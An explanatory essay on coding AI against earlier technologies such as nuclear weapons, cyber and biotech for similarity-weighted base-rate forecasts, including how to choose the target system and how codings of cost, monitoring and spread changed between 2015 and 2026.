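# Coding AI as a Changing Technology in Forecasts Based on Historical Comparison

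## What does it mean to code AI against past technologies?

Forecasting by historical comparison means estimating what will happen with something new from what happened with earlier things of the same kind. Forecasters often apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI's own record is short and contains almost no examples of some of the outcomes that matter most, such as a lasting international ban or a catastrophe on the scale of a war. For example, a forecaster can look at how often governments kept earlier dangerous technologies from spreading and apply that rate to AI, with whatever adjustment seems right.

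*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of scholarship that draws lessons from the nuclear domain, lists fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain among the things writers have compared AI to. The usual technological comparisons are with nuclear power, the internet and aviation, and nuclear models dominate proposals about global catastrophe and international security. When a scholar reasons from one chosen precedent, someone who prefers another can argue equally well for a different conclusion. Some forecasters therefore make the comparison explicit by scoring AI and several earlier technologies numerically on the same list of properties. They then use the scores to compute how much weight each precedent should get.

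### Reference classes and base rates

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its starting frequency. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that set. If governments had banned two out of ten comparable weapons, the base rate for a ban would be 20 percent, and a forecaster would start there and then adjust for how the new case differs. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) cites two pieces of research on judgment to defend this approach. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that the "outside view", applied with equal skill, is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of the case. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner observed that the best forecasters typically begin from a base rate.

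Someone has to choose the reference class, and the choice can change the estimate more than a thousandfold. Freitas-Groff looked for base rates for human extinction caused by superhuman AI within fifty years. Known extinction threats, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological attacks, gave an average of about 0.005 percent. Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening gave 3.9 percent. The rise of newly intelligent species, humans above all, gave 6.7 percent, measured as the share of other species that died out as a result.

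Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side cites the class it prefers, and the argument ends up resting on intuition again. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not fatal, since some classes are more plausible than others and one can at least see which class a high or low estimate depends on. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't give forecasters a procedure for saying how much more plausible one class is than another.

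Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, discuss the same difficulty using the example of Mary, a surgical patient who wants to know her chance of a good result. Her physician can quote the operation's success rate, but the earlier patients differed from Mary in age, weight and blood pressure, and other surgeons operated on them in other hospitals. Counting only patients who match Mary on everything may leave nobody to count, while counting everyone includes people who hardly resemble her. They propose keeping every past patient in the calculation and giving more weight to those who are more like Mary.

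### Attributes and codings

A forecaster has to define "more like" before calculating with it. For Mary, the definition comes from the measurable characteristics of patients. For technologies, the forecaster has to list *attributes*, the properties on which to compare them, and give each technology a value on each attribute. That value is called a *coding*, as is the act of assigning it. The result is a table with one row for each technology and one column for each attribute.

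Several columns are necessary because a single precedent can fit well in one respect and badly in another, and recording only whether AI is like or unlike it would lose that information. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), for example, compares AI with nuclear technology. With both, a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, and the same capability serves peaceful and hostile purposes. But AI spreads faster, and newcomers need less to adopt it.

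*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Allen and Chan, 2017), a Belfer Center report, studies four earlier military technologies (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech) to advise the United States government on AI. Its coding scheme has five dimensions. Destructive potential is the harm that a technology can do. Cost is what a state or group must spend to acquire it, and complexity is the skill and infrastructure it requires. Dual use is the degree to which civilian and military versions share the same technology. Difficulty of espionage and monitoring is how hard it is for outsiders to find out what someone has built. The direction of each scale needs care, because a high value on cost means that few can afford the technology, while a high value on the fifth dimension means that it is easy to hide.

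The cells for the cost and complexity of nuclear weapons are among the easiest to fill. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* points out that fission needs rare materials and elaborate facilities, so both values belong near the top of the scale. Aerospace rates high on dual use. Allen and Chan's example is the Rolls-Royce Nene, a jet engine that Britain sold to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers developed from it the engine of the MiG-15 fighters that flew against Western pilots in Korea.

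Biotech is harder to code. Allen and Chan report that bioweapons became cheaper and simpler over time, and that this led the United States to switch from developing them aggressively to voluntary restraint, presumably because a weapon that poor states can also make gives a rich state little advantage. Biotech therefore has no single correct value for cost, since "high" may be right for one decade and "low" for another. The fall in cost also helped produce the restraint, which a forecaster might want to count as a policy outcome.

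Allen and Chan used their comparison to draw lessons for policy, among them that governments can manage some arms races that they cannot avoid. To turn such a table into a probability, a forecaster must also replace the descriptions with numbers, say on a scale from 0 for the lowest value on an attribute to 1 for the highest. The numbers are more precise than the descriptions, and a forecaster cannot tell from the history of aviation whether "high" means 0.7 or 0.9.

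### From codings to a forecast

Suppose that AI and every comparison technology now have a value between 0 and 1 on each attribute. The forecaster takes one comparison technology, finds the absolute difference between its value and AI's on each attribute, and adds the differences up. With *m* attributes, the distance *d* is:

d = |AI₁ − past₁| + |AI₂ − past₂| + … + |AIₘ − pastₘ|

The *similarity weight* of that technology is 2 to the power of minus *d*:

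w = 2^(−d)

A technology with exactly AI's values has distance 0 and weight 1. At distance 1 the weight is one half, at distance 2 one quarter, and so on, halving with each further unit. The forecast is then the weighted share of cases in which the outcome occurred:

probability = (sum of the weights of the cases where it occurred) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Under this rule, the distance across five attributes cannot exceed 5, so even the least similar case possible keeps a weight of 1/32. Revising one attribute by 0.2 changes a case's weight by only about 13 to 15 percent. Revising all five by 0.2 doubles the weight if every change is toward the case and halves it if every change is away from it.

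The forecast depends only on the ratios between weights. If AI already scores above every comparison technology on some attribute, raising its score further adds the same amount to every distance and shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, so the forecast doesn't change. Recoding AI changes the forecast when it moves AI closer to some cases relative to others, and those cases had different outcomes.

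This is one simple choice of weighting among many. The general idea goes back to Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), whose *Case-Based Decision Theory* models a person as judging an act by how well it turned out before, with each past result weighted by how similar that occasion was to the present one. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) extended the idea from choices to probabilities in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*. They point out that the ordinary base rate is the special case of the weighted formula in which every past case gets the same weight. At the opposite extreme, a forecaster gives weight only to cases that match the new one exactly, and similarity weights cover the range between the two.

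*Axiomatization of an Exponential Similarity Function* (Billot, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2004) shows that a few conditions on a person's predictions together imply weights that fall exponentially with distance, as they do under the halving rule. One condition is that predictions stay the same when the new case and all the old ones shift by the same amount. Another is that if all the old cases lie in one direction from the new one, predictions stay the same when they all move equally further away, which generalizes the cancellation described above. Halving per unit of summed absolute difference satisfies these conditions, but so do steeper and gentler exponential rules and other measures of distance. *Empirical Similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2006) mentions 1/(1 + d) as another natural candidate. At distance 3, that rule gives a past case a weight of 1/4, compared with 1/8 under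 the halving rule, so distant precedents count for more.

Adding up the raw differences also assumes that a difference of 0.3 on cost matters as much as a difference of 0.3 on destructive potential, which may not be true. Gilboa and colleagues would instead estimate a weight for each attribute by predicting the outcomes of past cases from other past cases and choosing the weights that best fit the known outcomes. A hospital with thousands of patients can do this, but four technologies are too few to determine the weights of five attributes, and even twenty would be too few to estimate them well. In practice, the forecaster therefore relies on judgment to set the weights.

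There is some evidence from outside technology on whether similarity ratings improve forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions that people made in eight conflict situations. Unaided, the experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Under the structured procedure, experts listed analogies, rated how similar each was to the target situation, and matched each analogy's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast by rule. Accuracy rose to 46 percent, and to 60 percent among experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience with the closest one, though those experts may simply have known more. The result supports writing comparisons down and combining them mechanically, but a study of eight conflicts provides little evidence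 about whether the same gain would appear for technologies over decades.

The theorists acknowledge that their formula fails in some situations, and forecasts about AI face most of them. One is having few past cases. Billot and colleagues note that with a single past case the formula assigns probability 1 to whatever happened in it, and with four cases that all ended alike it does the same. A common fix is to start with a little imaginary evidence. Freitas-Groff's estimate for threatening inventions uses a prior equivalent to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. Since no invention has yet wiped out humanity, the resulting estimate of 3.9 percent depends heavily on that prior.

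The formula also cannot extend a trend. Gilboa and colleagues imagine cases with values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some variable, in which an outcome occurred 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the time. For a new case with value 5, most people would guess 50 percent, but a weighted average of the old cases cannot exceed 40 percent. If AI turns out to be harder to monitor than any earlier technology, the formula's estimate will still fall within the range of outcomes for those technologies.

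Gilboa and colleagues are troubled most by causal links between cases, and they doubt that anyone can define an objective probability for events linked the way wars are. Each war changes the odds of the next because governments learn from it, whereas one patient's operation rarely affects another's. Technologies look more like wars in this respect, since people who write AI policy study the nuclear record to repeat parts of it and avoid others. A similarity-weighted forecast for AI is therefore best read as a starting guess whose inputs can all be inspected.

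### AI's row in the table

The formula takes AI's row of values as given, much as a physician takes Mary's age and blood pressure on a particular day as given, but "AI" covers many systems whose values differ. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* describes AI as having low barriers to entry because models spread cheaply once a developer releases the weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. That coding is sensible for a model that people can download. For a company trying to train the most capable model in the world, cost and complexity are both high, and a nuclear programme looks like a closer match. A system that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did does not exist yet, so any cost a coder enters for it is a forecast. Allen and Chan, writing in 2017, discussed existing machine learning and future progress side by side.

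The coding also depends on the date. Bioweapons became cheaper over decades, slowly enough for a coder to pick a year and defend the choice. The values coded for AI can change in the few years between the coding and the forecast event. The distances and weights then change too, so a forecast that relied mainly on nuclear weapons can come to rely on cyber, even though the historical record hasn't changed.

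## Which AI should a coding describe: today's systems, the next ones, or a transformative system?

A forecaster filling in AI's row has to choose a *target*, the system or systems that the values describe. There are usually three options. *Deployed systems* are the AI in ordinary use at a stated date, such as chatbots and coding assistants. *Frontier systems* are the most capable systems that exist at that date or that developers expect soon after it, including unreleased ones. *Transformative AI* is a hypothetical system that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

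### The case for each target

Anyone can observe deployed systems. If two coders disagree about what a chatbot costs to use, they can look up the price. Coders can also score these systems as they score aviation or the internet, from things that have already happened. The drawback is that ordinary use lags behind what the technology can do, a gap that OpenAI's policy statement *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls "immense".

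Near-term policy has to deal with frontier systems. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposes an international body that would inspect only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, and would leave companies and open-source projects below it alone. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged federal pauses on AI training. Such a pause would apply to models that nobody has built yet. A forecaster would learn little about whether the government will adopt such a policy from a row of values for the chatbots already on sale.

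A coding that uses the label "frontier" should also record whether the developer has released the system. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026. It also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January. Customers kept access to the existing models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). At that point, "Anthropic's frontier system" could have meant the best model available to customers, any newer model the company was holding back, or a model whose training had not begun.

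Today's systems, the next ones, and a transformative system would get different codings. Outside researchers can test a released model, but for an unreleased one they depend mostly on what the developer chooses to tell them. They may not even know the model exists, so unreleased systems should get a higher value for difficulty of monitoring. For a model whose training hasn't started, every value is a projection, including the cost.

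Many long-range forecasts concern transformative AI. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky explicitly forecast "PASTA", meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, rather than the AI of that year. Karnofsky put the chance of something close to PASTA at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The price of a 2021 chatbot is of little use in predicting what would follow the arrival of such a system.

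Writers disagree about what "transformative" means, however, and the definition can determine which historical case AI is compared to before anyone scores anything. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found four definitions in use, all somewhat ambiguous, and proposed three levels instead. "Narrowly transformative" AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI, the level that matches the definition used here, would bring change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A coder who has the narrow level in mind, for example, is already thinking of nuclear weapons.

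The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) used a different test, whether AI replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Either a single general system or a collection of narrow ones could pass it. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, is similarly loose. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a volume of separate papers whose editors let each author define AGI. Averaging those authors' codings would combine descriptions of somewhat different systems.

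### Rows that mix targets

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders discussed the AI systems then in use separately from superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than AGI. They judged that the existing systems posed risks in line with those of other internet technologies and that society's usual approaches seemed appropriate. For superintelligence, they cited nuclear energy and synthetic biology as precedents and proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Their judgment about existing systems deserves some suspicion, because a company that sells such systems has an interest in concluding that they need little new regulation. Still, a forecaster could easily code the statement as two rows, one for existing systems and one for superintelligence.

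Allen and Chan's row for AI, in their 2017 Belfer Center report, is harder to use because its ratings describe different systems. They rate AI's destructive potential as high, partly because a future superintelligence might threaten humanity. They rate its cost as "potentially low" because small teams could already do a lot with the software available in 2017. Each rating is defensible, but those teams could not have built a superintelligence.

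A row that combines two targets can resemble a precedent that fits neither target. The table below uses invented values between 0 and 1 for two of the five attributes. The distances are the summed absolute differences defined earlier.

| Row for AI | Destructive potential | Cost | Distance to nuclear (1.0, 1.0) | Distance to cyber (0.4, 0.3) | Distance to bioweapons (0.9, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
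| Deployed systems | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Transformative AI | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Mixed | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With these numbers, deployed AI looks most like cyber and transformative AI looks most like nuclear weapons. The mixed row looks most like biological weapons, a cheap technology that can kill very large numbers of people. The forecaster would give the most weight to the history of biological weapons, including the American decision to stop developing them, only because two cells in the row describe different kinds of AI.

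In defense of Allen and Chan, the mixed row would correctly describe the future if very powerful AI turned out to be cheap, which is possible. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year and that the number of groups working toward it was growing rapidly. But the claim needs evidence about future costs, and what a small team could do with 2017 software is weak evidence. OpenAI later estimated that the cost of a given level of AI capability had been falling about fortyfold a year. That estimate concerns a fixed level of capability, so the most capable system could still become more expensive over the same period.

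Newer work also mixes today's AI with future systems. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* bases its claim of low barriers to entry on models that people can download, but it supports its comparison with nuclear technology by citing dangers such as runaway automation and autonomous agents whose goals don't match what people want. At least some of those dangers would come from systems more capable than the downloadable models.

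Works that draw the same historical comparison can be about different kinds of AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers 43 works. Some study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945, and compare AI researchers to physicists who knew that a bomb was possible. These works are about AGI or superintelligence. Others study the regulation of nuclear power plants for lessons about the AI that companies are building and selling. Counting how many scholars find AI "like nuclear" would therefore combine answers to different questions.

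### Vermeer's conditional answer

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, does not code AI. It limits its subject to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and adds that even this is not one technology, since its applications differ in users, resources and risks. Its table has columns for nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, but not for AI. The table compares the four technologies on whether they pose security or safety risks, whether they are dual use, whether competing to develop them is hard, and whether they involve physical assets that someone can control. Nuclear technology gets a "yes" on all four properties, while encryption gets a "yes" on risk and dual use but a "no" on the other two. Some answers hold only for a certain period. The internet's barriers,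 for example, are "decreasing over time".

In place of that column, Vermeer describes three ways in which AI could develop and names a precedent for each:

- If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, then parts of nuclear governance may be useful.
- If AI poses minimal risks, the internet is the better model, and governments can leave most of the work to private bodies that set standards by consensus.
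- If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, governments may want to act aggressively. The history of encryption is a warning against this, because American export controls failed to stop the software from spreading. Vermeer suggests looking to genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on rules.

Each of these is a *conditional coding*, a set of values that holds only if AI develops in a stated way. Its advantage over Allen and Chan's row is that the values within each scenario belong together. If dangerous AI turns out to be expensive, the forecaster knows which precedent to consult without having to guess the cost in advance. But a forecast also needs a probability for each scenario, and the three scenarios don't cover every case. AI could be dangerous and expensive while offering nothing physical to control, for example if developers needed rare expertise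 but could train on ordinary, scattered computers. Vermeer says that a lack of controllable assets would limit the nuclear model, but doesn't name a precedent for that case. The descriptions are also coarse. Vermeer points out that the features in the nuclear scenario could describe automated vehicles too.

Even this careful treatment changes what it means by AI from one detailed comparison to the next. In the comparison with nuclear technology, AI has an "extremely high threshold" of technology and expertise, which is true for a company building a frontier model. In the comparison with encryption, the worry is that governments could not stop open-source models from spreading, and a user of an open-source model faces no such threshold. Leaving AI out of the table does not prevent this inconsistency if the surrounding text describes AI differently for each precedent.

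### Horowitz and Kahn's objection to the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear comparison outright in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Their three reasons do not all concern the same AI.

They argue that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. The geopolitically important use of fission is in weapons, whereas most uses of AI will probably be commercial, and people can already download and modify many advanced models. As a description of deployed systems, this is hard to dispute.

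Horowitz and Kahn's argument about controlling access concerns frontier systems and includes a forecast. A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which a group of suppliers can withhold. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. A few firms dominate its production, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect other producers to catch up. Much of their argument also depends on the claim that open-source models that trail the frontier may be good enough for most business, criminal and core military uses, in which case controlling the frontier would achieve little. That claim doesn't help if the outcome of interest depends on something that only the best systems can do.

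Their remaining argument is that nuclear weapons have binary strategic value. Even an old, crude bomb changes a state's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage and so have a binary effect, but set it aside as "an ambiguous and unproven concept". The argument therefore covers only AI short of superintelligence, a scope that is reasonable for policy in 2025 but poor for a forecast about 2050.

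Read this way, Horowitz and Kahn disagree with OpenAI's leaders less than the titles suggest. Both treat the AI of their day as unlike nuclear weapons, but they disagree about whether superintelligence is real enough to plan for. One of Horowitz and Kahn's practical conclusions may also apply to AGI. Contributors to the volume on AGI by Kreps and colleagues, which Horowitz co-edited, broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. It is plausible that this property of present AI will extend to AGI, but a coder who relies on that reasoning should record it as an assumption.

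### Does coding a posited system assume the answer?

Critics can object that coding transformative AI is circular. Suppose the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and the coder gives transformative AI the top score for destructive potential because such a system could cause one. The forecast then seems to rest on the coder's opinion about the question it is supposed to answer.

This problem is narrower under the similarity formula, because a high score for destructive potential only shifts weight toward past technologies that also scored high, whatever their outcomes were. Nuclear weapons score as high as any technology, but Vermeer notes that no state has used one in war since 1945. If the forecaster defines the outcome as a nuclear war after that date, they record the nuclear case as a "no", and scoring AI as more similar to nuclear weapons lowers the estimate.

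The circularity becomes serious when coders score the past with hindsight. If they score destructive potential by how many people each technology went on to kill, the attribute is nearly a copy of the outcome, and giving AI a high score amounts to predicting the catastrophe. A forecaster can guard against this by scoring each past technology on what it was physically capable of, or on what informed people believed before the outcome was known. Rerunning the forecast without the attribute also shows how much the result depends on it.

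Definitions can also introduce circularity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by the potential for practically irreversible social change, so giving such a target a high score for social impact repeats the definition. If transformative AI is defined by the survey's threshold of half of all useful work, the definition already settles whether it will displace workers. Karnofsky's PASTA is less prone to this problem because it is defined by what the system can do, which leaves its effects on society open.

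Because a definition of that kind does not include high destructive potential, people can still disagree about it and give reasons. In the volume on AGI, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, nor give it a perfect defense. Fearon worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Miles Brundage expects faster and broader danger, in part because competitors cut corners on safety. A coder who sided with Fearon could reasonably give AGI a lower value than nuclear weapons for destruction by states and a high value for destruction by small groups.

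The evidence about AI is still weaker than the evidence about nuclear weapons. Vermeer observes that scenarios of nuclear war were realistic and well defined, while scenarios of AI catastrophe lack the same detail and rigor. A coder can give both technologies a 0.9, basing the nuclear score on the bombing of Hiroshima and decades of weapons tests and the AI score on an argument. The formula treats the two scores identically, so the coder has to record the difference in evidence separately, for instance by giving a range for AI.

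### Does coding present systems describe something that will be gone?

Coding only deployed systems avoids most speculation about future systems, but the coded values may be out of date before the forecast resolves. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produce most of the leading AI developers' code. In late 2025 OpenAI described similar progress, from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to ones that take more than an hour. If the cost of a given capability kept falling fortyfold a year, something that cost a million dollars would cost about sixteen dollars three years later, and a coder would have to change the value for cost.

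Some properties should last longer. AI development produces digital files, which people can copy at almost no expense however capable the system is. AI has been dual-use throughout and seems likely to remain so. So the objection applies fully to cost, complexity and destructive potential, but less to dual use and perhaps less to the difficulty of monitoring. OpenAI also expects daily life to change less than capabilities do because "the way we live has a lot of inertia", and many organizations will still be running old systems years after better ones exist. A coding of today's systems will therefore go out of date faster for some attributes and questions than for others.

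### Matching the target to the question

The two objections pull in opposite directions. A natural compromise is to code the system one expects to exist when the outcome is decided, which may be well before the forecast resolves.

The rule works well in the first case, a forecast of the share of firms that will be using AI a year from now, and the evidence is good. Firms will decide during the year, mostly by looking at products already on sale, so the rule selects deployed systems with some allowance for expected releases. Unreleased models matter only if their developers release them in time, and a pause like Anthropic's makes that less likely for one company's products. The rule also helps define "cost" as the price to the user plus the expense of reorganizing work around the tool, since a firm that buys a subscription doesn't care what the developer spent on training.

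The choice is harder when the forecast is about an international agreement by 2030. If governments reach one, they will probably settle its terms between about 2028 and 2030, so under the rule, the coding should describe the frontier systems of those years. The frontier systems of 2026 could be up to four years old by then, and Amodei saw AI go from writing almost no code to writing most of a company's code in the same length of time. The forecaster therefore has to project what frontier systems will be like when the terms are settled.

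Projecting the frontier is still not enough, because governments negotiate over what they expect as well as what exists. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy before anyone had tested a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also reports one explanation for why the American plan for such control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed while the 1968 non-proliferation treaty succeeded. The Soviet Union saw the earlier plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On this account, the bomb's destructiveness alone did not decide the outcome. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that stability with AGI depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, even when they are wrong.

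For a treaty, the rule should be amended so that the target is the system the decision makers will have in mind, which could be a future superintelligence or an outdated impression of a chatbot. Difficulty of monitoring should still be coded for the systems that inspectors would have to inspect. A single forecast may therefore need values from two targets. This avoids Allen and Chan's problem as long as the forecaster labels each value with its target and can explain why the outcome depends on that target.

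An agreement could also change the AI it is meant to govern. If governments agreed in 2028 to halt large training runs, the most advanced systems of 2030 would be weaker than the forecaster had projected. Companies can have the same effect on a smaller scale. According to Johnson, Amodei said that Anthropic might extend its delay if its safety and security progress by January was not satisfactory. The system "expected to exist" therefore depends partly on the policies being forecast, which a single projected row does not show.

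The last question is whether, after transformative AI arrives, people will lose control of AI, meaning they can no longer correct it or shut it down. The rule clearly selects transformative AI, because the question presupposes it. Each cell in a row for present systems would be easier to defend, but the row would not describe the systems the question is about. The coding is also most speculative here, and history offers the least guidance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that no single technology clearly caused change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which seems to have come from clusters of technologies and other social factors. A table of individual inventions may therefore contain no close match for transformative AI, though the formula will still produce a number.

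Karnofsky usefully separates the arrival of transformative AI from what follows. He gives a 50 percent chance that it arrives by 2060 and, if it does, at least a 50 percent chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. Multiplying the two gives at least 25 percent. That outcome is broader than loss of control, since it includes a world run by digital people, and the arrival estimate dates from 2021. The separation is useful whatever the numbers are, because the coding of transformative AI enters only the second judgment. Neither the possibility that no such system appears nor doubt about its arrival date then affects the values coded for cost or destructive potential. Combining forecasts across different scenarios is a further problem.

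For this question, the rule also needs to specify how long after its arrival the system is coded. In its first months, a transformative system might run in one company's data centers, at enormous cost and watched by a few hundred employees. Several years later, many groups might have copies, and the system would score lower on cost and might be much harder to monitor. A forecaster who thinks control is most likely to fail early should code the expensive, concentrated version, and one who thinks it will fail through gradual spread should code the cheap, widely copied version.

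## How do codings made around 2015, 2020 and 2025 differ?

In 2017, Allen and Chan coded AI as having "few if any" physical markers of its development and thought that powerful capabilities could cost under $1 million. By 2024, researchers were proposing to govern AI by controlling its chips, and a single training run could cost $40 million. Comparing documents from different years shows which of the values coded for AI changed, by how much and, to some extent, why.

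The documents have to date from the years being coded, because later accounts can misjudge earlier conditions. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford programme in which a panel of experts answers the same standing questions every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the main conclusions of the 2026 panel, which compared the present with 2021. One is that military AI has gone from hypothetical to a transformative force in active conflicts. But in 2019 the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the United States Congress, wrote that AI was already part of military operations in Iraq and Syria. A coder who used the 2026 account to fill in the earlier years would enter too low a value for military AI.

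### Sources and their targets

For 2015 to 2017, nearly everything comes from Allen and Chan, whose row mixes the software of the day with a possible superintelligence.

The middle window, 2019 to 2021, has more authors. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) defines AI very broadly, as information-processing techniques for performing a goal-oriented task, but its figures on computing describe the largest training runs. The Congressional Research Service wrote about military applications. Sophia Hatz summarizes three other works from these years in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Maas (2019) wrote mainly about military AI, Chesterman (2021) about international institutions for AI in general, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) about powerful future AI.

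Authors writing between 2024 and 2026 usually specify a narrower kind of AI. Vermeer covers only generative AI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, covers only frontier systems that can plan, reason and coordinate. Hatz also reviews Sastry and colleagues (2024), who write about AI that needs large numbers of specialized chips.

This last window also has measurements that the earlier ones lack. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates what developers spent on their largest runs, and Poleg charts newer estimates of the same kind in *The price of the frontier*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR measured how long a task AI can complete. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and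 Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) quotes the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford, on the share of models that companies produce.

Each cell below names the source, then the target, then the coding. A dash means that none of these documents supplies a value.

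| Attribute | 2015–2017 | 2019–2021 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching the frontier | Allen and Chan, mixed target: potentially low, under $1 million for powerful capabilities | Daniels and Chang, largest training runs: no dollar figure, but computing doubles every 3.4 months | *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, frontier: $40 million for GPT-4. Poleg, frontier: hundreds of millions by July 2026 |
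| Physical assets that can be monitored | Allen and Chan, mixed target: "few if any" | Maas and Chesterman, military AI and AI in general: software is hard to monitor. Daniels and Chang, advanced chips: a few countries hold the key inputs | Sastry and colleagues, AI that needs many chips: hardware is tangible and its supply chain concentrated |
| Spread of capable models | Allen and Chan, software of 2017: small teams can do a lot with it | – | Raschka, open-weight models: about three months behind. Epoch AI, the same in cybersecurity: six to seven months |
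| State or private control | – | Zaidi and Dafoe, powerful future AI: non-state actors prominent | AI Index, quoted by OODA Loop, notable frontier models of 2025: over 90 percent from industry |
| Generality | – | Maas, AI as a whole: a general-purpose technology | Pruet and colleagues, frontier: one model converses, programs, translates and does mathematics |
| Autonomy | Allen and Chan, existing military systems: partial | Congressional Research Service, military research: semiautonomous and autonomous vehicles | METR, public frontier models: tasks of up to 27 hours, completed half the time |
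| Destructive potential | Allen and Chan, mixed target: high | Daniels and Chang, military AI: risk of accidents, no overall rating | Smith on the AI100 panel, deployed systems: major cyber risk and a transformative role in wars |
| Agreement about the risks | – | Chesterman, AI in general: nothing like the response to Hiroshima | Vermeer, generative AI: no consensus. Pruet and colleagues, frontier: no consensus on what security requires |
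| Dual use | Allen and Chan, mixed target: military and commercial | Maas, and Zaidi and Dafoe: yes | Vermeer, generative AI: yes |

The first column is the weakest because three of its cells are empty and the rest all come from Allen and Chan. Hatz cites one other work from the period, Geist (2016), among those that found AI hard to verify because it is software. That supports Allen and Chan's coding of monitoring, but nobody in this set checks their other codings.

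### Cost at the frontier

Allen and Chan's figure of $1 million was reasonable in 2017 but soon went out of date. Poleg's chart, which uses Epoch AI's estimates in 2023 dollars, starts in 2016, when the most expensive known training run had cost less than $1 million. By July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions. There were already signs in 2017 that the coding would go out of date, since the 3.4-month doubling that Daniels and Chang cite began in 2012.

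The cause was scaling, or building models with ever more computing and data. The AI100 panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years. Pruet and colleagues report that developers built the largest models of early 2026 with more than ten billion times the computing used for the largest of 2010.

Spending on training rose more slowly than computing because chips became cheaper per unit of computation, but it still rose fast. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that the cost of a frontier run, at cloud rental prices, has multiplied by about 2.5 every year since 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 3.1). Over five years, that compounds to about a hundredfold, with a range of roughly 40-fold to 290-fold. A small upward adjustment to this year's value is therefore not enough when forecasting an event five years away.

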